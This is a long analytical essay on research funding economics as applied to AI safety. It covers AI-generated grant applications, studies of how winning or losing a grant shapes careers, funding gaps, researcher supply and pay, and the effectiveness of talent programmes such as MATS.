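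Small grants need especially short forms. Applicants to AusHSI's "streamlined" scheme spent only about seven days on a proposal, but the average award was AU$57,000. Across eligible applications, that came to around 135 working days for every AU$100,000 awarded. This was nearly five times the figure for NHMRC applicants, who spent about 28 days per AU$100,000 even though their proposals ran to 80 to 120 pages.

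### When AI writes the applications

Funders have relied on the effort of applying to limit the number of applications. AI now does much of that work, and can do it even for people with no serious project. Geraint Rees of University College London says that with AI agents, the cost of producing one more application "falls to zero" (*New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, Times Higher Education).

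Rees and James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), found that applications to 12 funders around the world have risen 57% since the launch of ChatGPT, according to RoRI's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*. They can't yet say how much of this increase is due to AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*.

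The effect of a low success rate is hard to judge, as the European Research Council's Starting Grants show. Applications rose 60% in a year to 7,710, and the council expects to fund about 373, or one in 20. But the council had also widened eligibility, from two to seven years after a doctorate to zero to ten. Mari Moora, a former panel member, told ERR News that she thought AI was a major cause of the rise. She had read many more applications that seemed largely AI-written, some of which cited sources that don't exist. She recognised them partly because they were dull and had no original ideas, so she may have missed better ones. If the added applications are mostly weak ones like those she recognised, a strong applicant has about the same chance as before, and the fall in the success rate looks worse than it is.

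Better-written applications may cause more trouble than bad ones, because reviews become less reliable when scores bunch near the top. The preprint *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* reports that only about 5% of proposals for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships now score below the 70% quality threshold, compared with about 20% in earlier years. The drop coincided with the spread of AI tools, but that doesn't prove the tools caused it.

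In Gross and Bergstrom's model, a funder learns from a strong proposal only because people with poor ideas find it hard to write one. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) makes a similar point about coherent work plans and polished writing, which used to be signs of serious preparation. If AI makes them easy for everyone to produce, applicants waste less time, but the funder can no longer use them to decide whom to fund.

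Suppose AI cuts the time needed to write an expression of interest for the Alignment Project from eight hours to one, and the number of applicants doubles to 1,600, while the project still shortlists 101 and funds 60. The success rate falls from 7.5% to 3.75%, but applicants' combined time per award also falls, from 208 hours to 128. Staff reading time doubles from 800 hours to 1,600, close to a full year's work for one person.

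Funders have begun to limit applications. NIH (2025) allows each lead investigator six a year, starting with those due on 25 September 2025, after AI tools let investigators submit more than 40 in a single round. With about three reviewers for each, 40 applications need around 120 critiques. The limit prevents such extreme cases, but NIH expects it to affect relatively few people. It doesn't stop thousands of researchers from each sending one more application than they used to. The European Research Council had planned to make applicants with low scores wait longer before reapplying, but dropped the plan for its 2027 calls when researchers objected.

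NIH also refuses to treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original ideas, and uses software to detect them. This rule is hard to enforce fairly because a researcher may have a good idea and use AI to write about it in a second language. Coefficient's automatic filter for AI-generated submissions to Project Tailwind could reject good ideas for the same reason. Moora suggests checking for invented references, which is safer because it catches carelessness whether a person or an AI did the writing.

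UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British government's main research funder, aims to cut the time it takes to process applications by at least half by 2031, partly through automation and by managing demand, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). In one UKRI-funded cybersecurity call, AI eliminated half the applications before anyone read them, and the organiser, CRANE, agreed to reassess them all after protests (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed*, 2026).

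Rees and Wilsdon would put more weight on the people and teams behind a proposal and less on the text. AI safety funders already do some of this through interviews and references. But Trattner and LaRosa object in *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (2026) that a track record partly reflects who got money earlier. Rees and Wilsdon recognise this danger and suggest setting some money aside for newcomers, who would still need a way to build a record. Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants, judged by how much uncertainty they would resolve. In AI safety, this could mean paying a newcomer for a month to run a first experiment. A grantmaker would learn more from the result than from another thousand words of proposal, and the result would be harder to fake with AI.

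## Does winning or losing a grant change who enters and stays?

Most people who apply for an AI safety grant don't get one. Some reapply or find another funder, and others take a different job. A funder that wants the field to grow needs to know how often rejection drives good people away, and whether grantees leave when their money runs out before renewal. Economists and sociologists have measured both effects in other sciences.

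### Comparing people on either side of the line

Grant winners usually go on to do better than losers. This doesn't prove that the grants helped, because funders try to pick people who would have done well anyway. Regression discontinuity avoids this problem. Suppose a funder ranks 100 proposals and has money for 20. Reviewers can barely tell the 20th from the 21st, so those two applicants are probably about equally good. If the people ranked 19th and 20th later do much better than those ranked 21st and 22nd, but no worse than those ranked 17th and 18th, the award is the most likely reason.

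A comparison of applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff is invalid if they can manipulate their own scores to cross it, or if something besides the award changes there. It also measures the award's effect only for applicants near the cutoff. The effect may differ for very strong applicants, who might carry on after a rejection, and for weak ones, who might be right to give up.

Some funders don't follow their scores exactly, so a few people below the line get money and a few above it don't. Researchers then divide the jump in the outcome by the jump in the chance of funding:

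effect of funding = (outcome just above − outcome just below) / (share funded just above − share funded just below).

If 80% of applicants just above the funding line get funded and 30% of those just below it do, and those above the line are 10 percentage points more likely to apply again, the estimated effect of funding on applying again is 10/0.5, or 20 percentage points.

### Early winners keep winning

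*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) applied this method to the Veni, a Dutch grant of €250,000 for researchers who have recently finished a PhD. The Dutch research council funds Veni applicants strictly in order of score. The table compares the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

| | Just above the line | Just below the line |
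|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

Over eight years, applicants just above the funding line received about €180,000 more from later Dutch and European grants than those just below it. This was more than twice as much, not counting the Veni itself. Applicants with neighbouring ranks on the same side of the line had similar later funding, so a difference in ability probably doesn't explain the gap. Sociologists call this pattern, in which early success makes later success more likely, the Matthew effect or cumulative advantage.

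Part of the gap exists because losers stopped applying, though most of them had not left academia or the country. Among applicants for a mid-career grant, 44% of the earlier winners succeeded (26/59), compared with 25% of the near misses (10/40). If the near misses had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant, closing nearly a third of the gap.

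The rest of the gap comes from the winners' higher success rate. Reviewers may have been impressed by the earlier award, or the winners may have used their time and money to write better proposals. Bol and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations, but they found no jump in publications or citations at the funding line, so the winners' advantage doesn't seem to come from producing more or better-cited research. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of British medical grants, similarly found that winners brought in more research income afterwards, but across the whole sample their academic output was otherwise no different.

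The Veni's parent programme is the main source of money for young Dutch scientists, so being turned down for a Veni may do more damage than being turned down for one of several possible AI safety grants. But an AI safety newcomer also needs a track record to persuade the next funder, and has fewer other ways to build one than a university researcher does.

### Does rejection make people better?

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019), a study of NIH applicants, seems to point the other way. It compared 561 junior scientists who scored just well enough for an R01, a major NIH project grant, with 623 who just missed. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. Before the decision, the two groups were alike on all ten characteristics the researchers checked, including publications, citations and experience.

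Near misses were more likely than near winners to leave the NIH system. By the following year, the share still active there was 11.2 percentage points lower among near misses. After adjusting for imperfect cut-offs, Wang and colleagues estimate that one near miss led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing from the system over the next ten years. Some may have continued their research abroad, at a company or with another funder's money.

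The near misses who stayed published about as many papers as the near winners, although they received $270,000 less from NIH in the first five years. In that period, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the near winners. They also did about as well as a group of applicants who had comfortably cleared the funding cutoff and had better records beforehand.

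Rejection may have taught the near misses something or made them work harder, or the weaker ones may have left, raising the average of those who remained. To test whether departures alone could explain the result, Wang and colleagues removed near winners until the same share of each group was left. They chose those with the fewest highly cited papers and the most publications overall, which made the remaining winners look better, but the near misses were still ahead.

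This test is less conservative than it looks, because it removes weak winners without making up for the strong ones who left. Suppose each group has ten people, whose later work would score from 1 to 10 regardless of the funder's decision. Among the losers, the five weakest leave and the rest average 8. Among the winners, the people scoring 4 and 9 leave for unrelated reasons, and the remaining eight average 5.25. Removing the three weakest of those eight raises the winners' average to 7.2. The losers' average is still higher, even though rejection improved nobody's work.

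This could easily happen if rejected researchers try again only when their recent papers are doing well. The near misses and near winners who stayed had similar records before the decision, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the two groups could still have stayed for different reasons. Wang and colleagues' regression discontinuity estimates of later citations have the same weakness, because they also cover only people who stayed. Wang and colleagues checked other explanations, such as better collaborators, more novel topics or a change of institution, and none accounted for the gap.

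The Dutch and American results may differ because the two teams followed different people. Bol and colleagues counted everyone, including people who never applied again, and found no difference in citations between narrow winners and near misses. Wang and colleagues counted only the people who stayed in the system. If rejection causes some researchers to stop competing, and those who continue are better than average, both results follow without rejection improving anyone. The funding results also fit this explanation. In the Dutch data, near misses who stop applying lower their group's average funding, so the gap between winners and near misses keeps growing. Among Americans who remained active, that gap disappeared after five years.

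Some people probably do learn from a rejection, but a funder shouldn't count on this as a benefit of turning them down. Wang and colleagues themselves warn against deliberately creating obstacles for junior scientists.

### When a renewal arrives late

People can also leave after their team wins a grant. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied renewed NIH R01 grants. About a fifth had a gap of more than 30 days between the old funding and the new, and half of these gaps lasted at least 88 days. Some gaps arose because federal budgets were late, and others because applicants had to revise and resubmit.

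The researchers linked university payrolls to tax records and compared staff in interrupted labs with staff in labs whose money arrived on time. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of a gap = change among interrupted staff − change among continuously funded staff.

This removes fixed differences between the two groups, but it assumes that their careers would have run parallel without the gap. Their paths were similar before it. The interrupted labs also weren't weaker by publication count, the usual measure. Those with a single R01 had published about 12 papers a year, compared with nine for the others.

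The table shows how much an interruption increased the share of people with no recorded earnings in the United States, averaged over the following five years.

| Staff | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All staff in labs with one R01 | 3.0 |
| Faculty | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Postdocs and graduate students | 6.1 |
| Other staff | 2.6 (weak evidence) |
| Born in the US | 3.5 |
| Born abroad | 1.8 (not significant) |
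| All staff in labs with several R01s | −0.9 (not significant) |

Some people leave even when a lab's funding continues. In continuously funded labs with one R01 grant, the share of people without US earnings rose from 4.2% just before the renewal date to 12.3% five years after it. An interruption in funding added three points to this eight-point rise. About half of the people it pushed out of US employment seem to have left the country, and most published less afterwards. Those who stayed in US jobs earned about 20% less than similar people in labs without a gap, so they hadn't just moved to better-paid work in industry.

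Junior staff bore nearly all the harm, probably because faculty have longer contracts. Labs with several large grants could move people from one grant to another. In interviews with Tham and colleagues, lab heads said that university bridge funding, meant to cover gaps between grants, was usually too small to save jobs. One technician had taken another job before the money arrived.

Funding gaps longer than 90 days were no more harmful than shorter ones. People have to decide whether to look for another job before they know how long a gap will last or whether the grant will be renewed. One university's union contract required lab heads to warn staff six months ahead if they had not yet secured funding. A funder that waits until the last month to renew a grant may therefore lose people even if the money arrives on time.

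### Who never applies?

Studies that compare grant winners with losers miss people who didn't apply. *Gender differences in peer reviewed grant applications, awards, and amounts* (Schmaling and Gallo, 2023) combined 55 sources on grants in 14 countries and the European Union. Women made up about 30% of applicants, less than their share of the people eligible. Women who applied won about as often as men, with a pooled difference of one percentage point in men's favour that was not statistically significant.

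The averages conceal some large differences. When people applied again, women's success rate was nine percentage points lower than men's, though this comes from only seven samples and mixes renewals with second attempts at rejected projects. *Gender differences in grant and personnel award funding rates* found that women were 11% less likely than men to win a grant from Canada's main health research funder, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. A funder should therefore check its own figures before concluding that it only needs to persuade more women to apply. In the British medical study, women who won an early grant improved their citations and influence more than women who didn't, which is another reason to look for good candidates who haven't applied.

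None of these studies measured savings or contacts. Contacts clearly matter in AI safety, because most of the money comes from funders that don't take general applications. Savings matter when a decision is slow. Suppose a researcher has to answer a job offer now but won't hear about a grant for three months. Let the grant be worth *G* to her, the job *J*, and the position she would be in with neither *F*. If her chance of winning is *p*, waiting makes sense when

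*p* > (*J* − *F*) / (*G* − *F*).

Suppose the grant is worth 100, the job is worth 70, and *F* is the value of ending up with neither. A researcher with savings might put *F* at 50, because she could afford to keep looking, and should wait for the grant if her chance of winning is above 40%. A researcher who couldn't pay rent might put *F* at 20, and would need a chance above 62.5%. The Alignment Project funded at most 7.5% of its applicants, so an ordinary applicant shouldn't turn down a good job to wait for a similar grant. If the funder decided before the job offer expired, both researchers could choose after knowing the result.

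Like a lack of savings, a visa tied to an employer can discourage someone from leaving a job to live on an individual grant, because they may have to leave the country. Tham and colleagues found signs of this. Foreign-born staff seemed less likely to leave university jobs after a funding gap, but nearly all of those pushed out of US employment left the country, compared with about 30% of their US-born counterparts. The researchers couldn't tell who was on a visa, so some of the difference may reflect family ties or preferences.

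There is less evidence about where applicants live. The Alignment Project received applications from 42 countries and funded projects in eight. That could happen without any bias, since a country with five applicants and a 7.5% success rate has a 68% chance of receiving no grants. The project could settle whether there was bias by publishing the number of applications and awards for each region, and how many applicants came from institutions it had never funded.

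### What people in AI safety report

None of the studies above followed AI safety applicants. Grantmakers and applicants in the field describe some of the same problems, but their accounts can't show how common those problems are or what would have happened otherwise.

Slow decisions are the most commonly cited reason that funders lose applicants. 80,000 Hours tells prospective grantmakers that replying a week sooner could determine whether an applicant takes a grant or a full-time job. It adds that when a funder finds a project late, the founder may already have given up and gone elsewhere. This is plausible, since the researchers Coefficient Giving funded as they left a major AI company had other offers. But 80,000 Hours was making a case for hiring more grantmakers, and it did not count how many applicants had left because of a delay.

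Coefficient Giving can also be slow to consider renewals, though Muehlhauser doesn't say whether any organisation has lost employees while waiting. In the NIH data, the people most likely to leave while waiting for a renewal were junior staff in groups that relied on one large grant, as many AI safety organisations do.

A commenter on his post points out that many AI safety grants support independent researchers for fairly short periods. Shorter grants need more renewals, and each renewal can leave a gap in funding. Suppose every renewal succeeds but a fifth arrive late, as at NIH, and delays are independent. Over five years, a researcher on six-month grants needs nine renewals and has an 87% chance of at least one gap. The chance is 59% with one-year grants and 20% with a single renewal halfway through. Independent researchers also have no university to move them to a teaching job while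 they wait.

The angriest testimony is about jobs and fellowships. An anonymous commenter on Muehlhauser's post complained that AI safety organisations say they are desperate for people and urge anyone in doubt to apply, then reject people because too many applied. Scott Alexander wrote that he no longer urges friends who seem suitable to apply when he sees such posts. Another commenter, who thought he was qualified to make grants in a neighbouring area, asked a couple of people whether it was worth applying and heard nothing back.

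Angry commenters aren't a fair sample of rejected applicants, and a grant competition may leave a different impression from a job search. But AI safety funders also tell people to apply if unsure. That encouragement may bring in outsiders who could do good work and wouldn't otherwise apply. It also means more people get rejected, and some of them may conclude that the invitation wasn't sincere. A funder can reduce this risk by stating next to the invitation how many people applied last time and how many succeeded.

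### Cheap ways to lose fewer people

Once a funder has decided to reject an applicant, telling them immediately takes almost no effort. Many funders hold every decision until the end of a round, so an applicant ruled out on the second day may wait three months to hear. An earlier answer would free them to accept other offers. The only evidence that this keeps people in the field is testimony, but it would be worth doing out of courtesy alone. A funder that can't decide quickly should at least give a date and warn applicants if it will miss it.

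Feedback has somewhat better support. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came to being funded, so that people with good proposals don't conclude that their chances are too low to try again. A grantmaker can do this in one sentence, such as "You ranked 23rd and we funded 20." This is probably more useful than general encouragement, which rejected applicants have learned to discount. Their study shows that applicants who narrowly miss funding apply less often, but it doesn't test whether telling them their rank changes this. Some of the Cooperative AI Foundation's applicants never resubmitted even after receiving feedback. People whose proposals were far from being funded also deserve to know, because inviting them to try again would waste more of their time.

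Tham and colleagues measured the harm that bridge funding is meant to prevent, but they didn't test bridge funding. They found no effect in labs with several large grants, which suggests that other money protects staff if there is enough of it. The median lab with one R01 spent $13,900 a month on staff, so three months of pay would have cost about $42,000 and lasted through roughly half of the interruptions. These labs had about seven people each in the sample, so an interruption pushed about 0.2 people per lab out of US employment. If bridge funding prevented all of these departures, it would cost around $200,000 for each person kept.

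An AI safety funder can usually provide bridge funding for less, because it knows how likely it is to renew its own grants. For the three researchers with $500,000 for a year's work on how models behave under testing, three months of bridge funding would cost $125,000. If the funder thinks renewal is 70% likely and would deduct the money from the next grant, the expected extra cost is 30% of that, or $37,500. If it decides not to renew, the team has three months to finish its work and find other jobs. The funder needs to promise the money before the old grant ends, because some staff may have accepted other offers by the time a gap begins.

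Deciding on renewals earlier would prevent many of these gaps. But if the funder decides six months before a one-year grant ends, it has only six months of work to judge. It could instead make the first grant 18 months long and decide after a year. This would cost more if the project went badly, but the staff would still have six months' notice and the funder would have twice as much work to judge.

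Referring near misses to other funders makes sense because applicants just below the funding line are similar to those just above it. In the Dutch data, the two groups had similar publication and citation records before and after the decision. If the applicant agrees, a referral should include the funder's reasons for rejecting the proposal, like the reasons Coefficient could share with the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

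Funders could also test these measures. They could tell a random half of the applicants they narrowly rejected exactly how close they came, send the other half the usual letter, and see who applies anywhere in the following year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share who apply from 40% to 59%, the size of the Dutch gap, they would need about 105 people in each group. The Alignment Project turned down only 41 shortlisted applicants in its first round, so several funders would have to run the trial together.

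## Can more money produce more researchers when AI companies hire from the same pool?

Since 2017, donors' money for AI safety has grown about three times as fast as the number of technical researchers. If the number of capable researchers can't rise quickly, extra money raises pay or moves people between employers instead of producing more research.

### How much of the money goes into pay

Most research spending pays salaries. When a government increases its research budget faster than the number of scientists can grow, much of the increase goes to higher pay for existing researchers. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found in American wage data that government research spending raised pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defence. He concluded that the usual estimates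 of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high.

Employers who received no government money also had to pay more. Postrel's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers, which had to compete with federally funded projects for electrical engineers. In AI safety, AI companies probably push up salaries more than grants do, because they have much larger budgets than donors. When a company raises its offers, a non-profit has to raise pay to keep its staff, and the same grant pays for fewer people.

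How bad this is depends on the elasticity of supply, ε, which is the percentage increase in the number of researchers when pay rises by 1%. If pay rises from *w*₀ to *w*, the number of researchers rises from *L*₀ to

*L* = *L*₀ × (*w*/*w*₀)^ε.

If total spending on pay, *w* × *L*, grows by a factor of *g*, the number of researchers grows by a factor of *g*^(ε/(1 + ε)).

*Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) estimates an elasticity of 0.14 for American inventors between 1970 and 2019. The table compares this with a hypothetical value of 1.5. Suppose that companies and non-profits each employ 500 safety researchers at $200,000 a year, and that donors then double the non-profits' pay budget to $200 million while the companies keep theirs at $100 million.

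| | Before | After, if ε = 0.14 | After, if ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per researcher | $200,000 | $285,000 | $235,000 |
| Researchers at companies | 500 | 350 | 425 |
| Researchers at non-profits | 500 | 701 | 850 |
| All researchers | 1,000 | 1,051 | 1,275 |

With the low elasticity, the non-profits gain 201 researchers, but 150 of them come from the companies, so the donors' extra $100 million adds 51 people to the field, at about $2 million each. With the high elasticity, the same money adds 275 people, at about $364,000 each.

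AI companies can also afford to match the higher pay. If they raise pay enough to keep all 500 of their researchers, the non-profits gain only 79 people with the low elasticity, and pay rises to about $345,000. With the high elasticity, the non-profits still gain 328.

The figure of 0.14 may be too low for AI safety. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues had no data on inventors' pay, so they measured how many more inventors sought patents in a field when the stock-market value of its patents rose. AI safety is also much smaller than the neighbouring field of machine learning, so it can grow a lot by attracting a small share of the people there. More than 2,000 people applied to a single cohort of MATS in 2026, which suggests that the supply of beginners responds readily. The supply of people who can lead a research project probably responds much less, because learning to lead one takes years.

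Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also argue that established firms sometimes hire researchers partly to make them more expensive for competitors. There is no evidence that AI companies hire safety researchers for this reason, but non-profits have to compete with the same higher salaries whatever the companies' motive.

Higher pay can keep researchers from leaving, and over several years it can persuade more people to train for the work. Coefficient's advice to grantees to budget for higher salaries therefore makes sense for each grantee, but the field gains much less if one grantee uses higher salaries to hire from another. A funder can check for this by asking where an organisation's last five recruits worked before.

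### Persuading academics to change topic

Another way to get experienced researchers is to persuade professors in other fields to take up AI safety. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how much money it takes to get biomedical scientists to change topics. He used NIH calls for applications that each set aside about $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He measured how similar each topic was to a scientist's earlier work, then looked at who applied.

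Myers (2019) writes in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a study summary for the London School of Economics, that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%. That is far more than any common type of NIH grant pays. An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a fairly small change would cost an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding.

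Whether researchers applied for a grant depended much more on how similar their existing work was to the call than on how much money was offered. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect on applying that being at the 80th percentile had. A funder will therefore get more applicants by choosing topics close to what people already study than by offering larger grants.

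The change may not last, either. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits at NIH. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. But the published version suggests that targeted calls attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

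The Alignment Project's grants averaged about £450,000. If AI safety were like biomedicine, a grant of this size would not persuade a professor in a distant field to rebuild a laboratory around alignment, but it might well persuade someone who already studies the reliability of machine-learning models to add a safety project. Switching is probably easier for people who work with a computer or a whiteboard than for NIH-funded researchers, since they have no equipment to replace. PhD students and postdocs also have less invested in their old topic than the professors they work for.

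Myers says he knows of no grant whose purpose is simply to let a scientist change focus. Funders nearly always expect papers. An AI safety funder could pay for a professor to spend a term away from teaching, guided by a safety researcher, before asking for a research proposal. The scientists in Myers's study also considered their chance of winning, so an offer to one well-chosen professor should be more persuasive than a competition that rejects 90% of applicants.

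### The route from a course to a job

Most newcomers are much earlier in their careers. A software engineer who wants to do AI safety research might take an introductory course for a few weeks, then spend three months on a fellowship with an experienced mentor. She might live on a grant for another six months or a year while she finishes her research, and use the paper to get a job. People in the field call this route the talent pipeline.

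BlueDot Impact runs the best-known introductory courses and has raised $35 million. It says 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. But *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist, found that BlueDot doesn't define "impactful roles" or say how many people it counted. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run one of the courses, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they are already interested, so you can't know which of their later steps the course caused.

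The largest mentored fellowship is MATS, Coefficient's favourite example of a small grant that grew. In summer 2022 it had 31 fellows and seven mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. Each cohort now has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and in autumn 2026 MATS began running three cohorts a year instead of two. Fellows research subjects such as interpretability, evaluations and governance, with mentors from AI companies and non-profits.

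MATS's unsigned analysis *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants to the summer 2026 cohort passed an initial screen by a language model. The model then scored their materials against set criteria, and 804 went on to choose mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers, or 5.7% of all applicants.

After the main programme, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS's *Summer 2026* says roughly 80% of those who apply get one. For fellows who get in, this covers much of what a first grant would otherwise pay for. Other newcomers rely on small grants from funders like BlueDot.

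When MATS was raising money for its 2026 cohorts, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. At that rate, a cohort of 126 would cost about $5.1 million. The cost per fellow is probably higher now, because MATS offers its winter 2027 fellows a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing power, which total $43,200 before housing, meals and travel. $40,800 could cover all this only if fellows leave much of the computing budget unspent or MATS gets it at a discount.

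### Does MATS create researchers or select them?

MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It earlier reported 80% for those who graduated before 2025, but the newer figure includes people who have had less time to find a job. About 10% of alumni have started an organisation. The usual example is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

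A fellowship that picks 6% of its applicants would have successful alumni even if it taught them nothing. Let *s* be the share of fellows who end up working in the field and *b* the share who would have done so without the programme. The cost of each additional person in the field is

cost per fellow / (*s* − *b*).

At a cost of $40,800 per fellow and with *s* at 75%, each additional person costs $81,600 if a quarter of the fellows would have entered anyway, and $272,000 if 60% would have. Donors pay well over either amount for a year or two of a senior researcher's time, but a funder choosing between programmes would want to know which estimate is closer to the truth.

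Nobody has published an estimate of *b*. None of the 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* has published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part, and only two give the response rate of the survey behind their claims. In a 2024 survey by MATS, one of the more open programmes, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. But only 46% of alumni replied, and "possibly" is weak evidence that the programme made a difference. MATS's own analysts advise treating its 2025 survey as an upper bound on the programme's effect, because successful alumni were more likely to respond.

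The audit also relies heavily on another answer from the 2024 survey. About 30% of alumni said they would have taken part for no stipend, and the author infers that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. This inference is weak, because someone who would do MATS unpaid may value it for a mentor she could not get elsewhere. The answer does suggest that some fellows don't need the stipend, but they may still need the programme.

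Kidd replied in the comments that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers faster, and doesn't claim that all of them would otherwise have stayed out of the field. In the survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months. If AI is advancing quickly, half a year of a good researcher's time is worth a lot. He also said that Coefficient had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times, but hasn't published the results.

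MATS could probably choose at random between candidates near the admission cutoff without getting much worse fellows. According to MATS (2026), information from the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three cohorts. A standard coding test predicted who got in, but not how well they then did. When a reader proposed admitting some applicants at random, Kidd objected that the field has only a few years and so shouldn't take slightly worse fellows. That objection would be strong if MATS could reliably tell who is slightly worse.

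MATS could get some evidence of its effect even without randomising. In summer 2026 it put 63 people on a waiting list, all of whom had been ranked by at least one mentor. In 18 months it could compare how many of them work on AI safety with how many of the 126 people who received offers do. Most of this information is public. With groups this size, the comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more, but three cohorts of the same size would lower that to about 12. The waitlisted applicants ranked lower, so some of any difference would still be due to selection.

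Getting a fellow into a job doesn't always add a researcher. If the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the programme has only changed who got the job. To find out, someone would have to ask employers how the fellow compared with their next choice, and none of the 17 programmes has published anything on this.

Smaller fellowships publish less about their results. LASR Labs, which takes 12 to 16 people at a time, says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship gives its figure, 58 of 83 alumni, only in an appeal for donations. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, is the only one of the 17 to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including the least flattering estimate. Kidd thinks it did so because it was struggling to raise money. If he is right, funders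 could get richer programmes to do the same by making it a condition of the grant.

The audit also found no comparison group for Anthropic Fellows, which an AI company runs. A company has less need for one because it can watch fellows work for months and hire those it likes. For the company, the programme has succeeded even if they would all have entered the field without it. A donor asked to support a similar programme needs better evidence than the number of fellows that companies hired.

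### Who is in short supply

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations said their biggest difficulty was finding senior people who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops, so organisations with money to spare still hire only people who need little supervision. These were impressions from a small group that MATS chose, and few of them worked on policy. But MATS trains juniors, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the shortage of senior people.

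Mentors are not especially scarce within MATS, where the number of fellows per mentor fell from more than four in 2022 to just over one in 2026. Many senior people will apparently give a fellow some of their time for ten or twelve weeks. Employers need people who will manage a new researcher for years, and such people are harder to find.

Weronika Żurek, whose field review the audit cites, estimates that research programmes will train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. That is about twice the 1,100 people in the most complete count of the field, though the count is probably too low and some people do more than one fellowship. If each senior researcher can supervise three juniors, 2,000 fellows would need 667 supervisors, but the same count found only about 600 technical researchers of any seniority.

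Paying for another 100 fellowships may therefore add few researchers, while helping ten good research leads enter the field could create jobs for 30 of the people already waiting. Żurek says experienced managers and grantmakers are also in short supply. Hazell thinks founding and scaling ambitious organisations is probably even more neglected than grantmaking. New organisations still need supervisors, though, since ten juniors and one overworked founder will not produce much research.

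MATS has started to adjust by adding a track for people who want to found organisations and, in its appeal for 2026 funding, proposing a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. It also places fellows with Coefficient's technical AI safety team as junior grantmakers, who help investigate grants and meet their mentor at least once a week. This trains grantmakers but takes up the time of the experienced staff whom Coefficient finds hard to replace.

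Some of MATS's interviewees wanted longer trials, because three months is often too short to tell whether someone can work independently. Others wanted four-week trials so that they could try out four or five times as many people. A short trial helps an employer find the few juniors who are ready now, while a long one gives the others time to become ready.

What employers want from junior hires is also changing. Most of the technical organisations still want people who can quickly run experiments on an existing line of research. Within two to five years, they expect AI to do more of this work, and they expect to need people who can choose good problems and recognise bad AI-written code. A funder who plans a two-year training programme around today's vacancies could train people for jobs that no longer exist when they finish.

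### When alumni join AI companies

Pay is part of why people move. An autumn 2026 MATS fellow gets $5,000 a month, equivalent to $60,000 a year, plus housing and meals. The non-profit Atlas Computing offers its strategists $140,000 to $200,000 a year. Kidd says MATS pays less than a full-time job at groups such as Redwood, METR or the UK's AI Security Institute, and that the best applicants would take such a job if they were offered one. Governments often pay less than companies. According to 80,000 Hours, the new government institutes had to find hundreds of people willing to turn down high-paying corporate jobs, and many of the people they hired came from non-profits and had gained their experience on grants.

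AI companies fill only some of their safety jobs from the pool that donors pay to train. MATS distinguishes research jobs, where people test new ideas, from product jobs, where people put those ideas into a company's products. Companies mostly fill product jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems. They hire some outsiders for research, especially specialists in areas such as evaluating language models. Several large organisations told MATS that they had room for more people but that internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. More trained applicants would not have increased the number of safety staff in those cases.

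The argument for welcoming an alumnus's move to a company is that some work can only be done there. A company that makes a model refuse dangerous requests must avoid making it worse at coding or following instructions, and only people inside can test that on the real product. A researcher there may also get the company to adopt a method that an outsider could only recommend.

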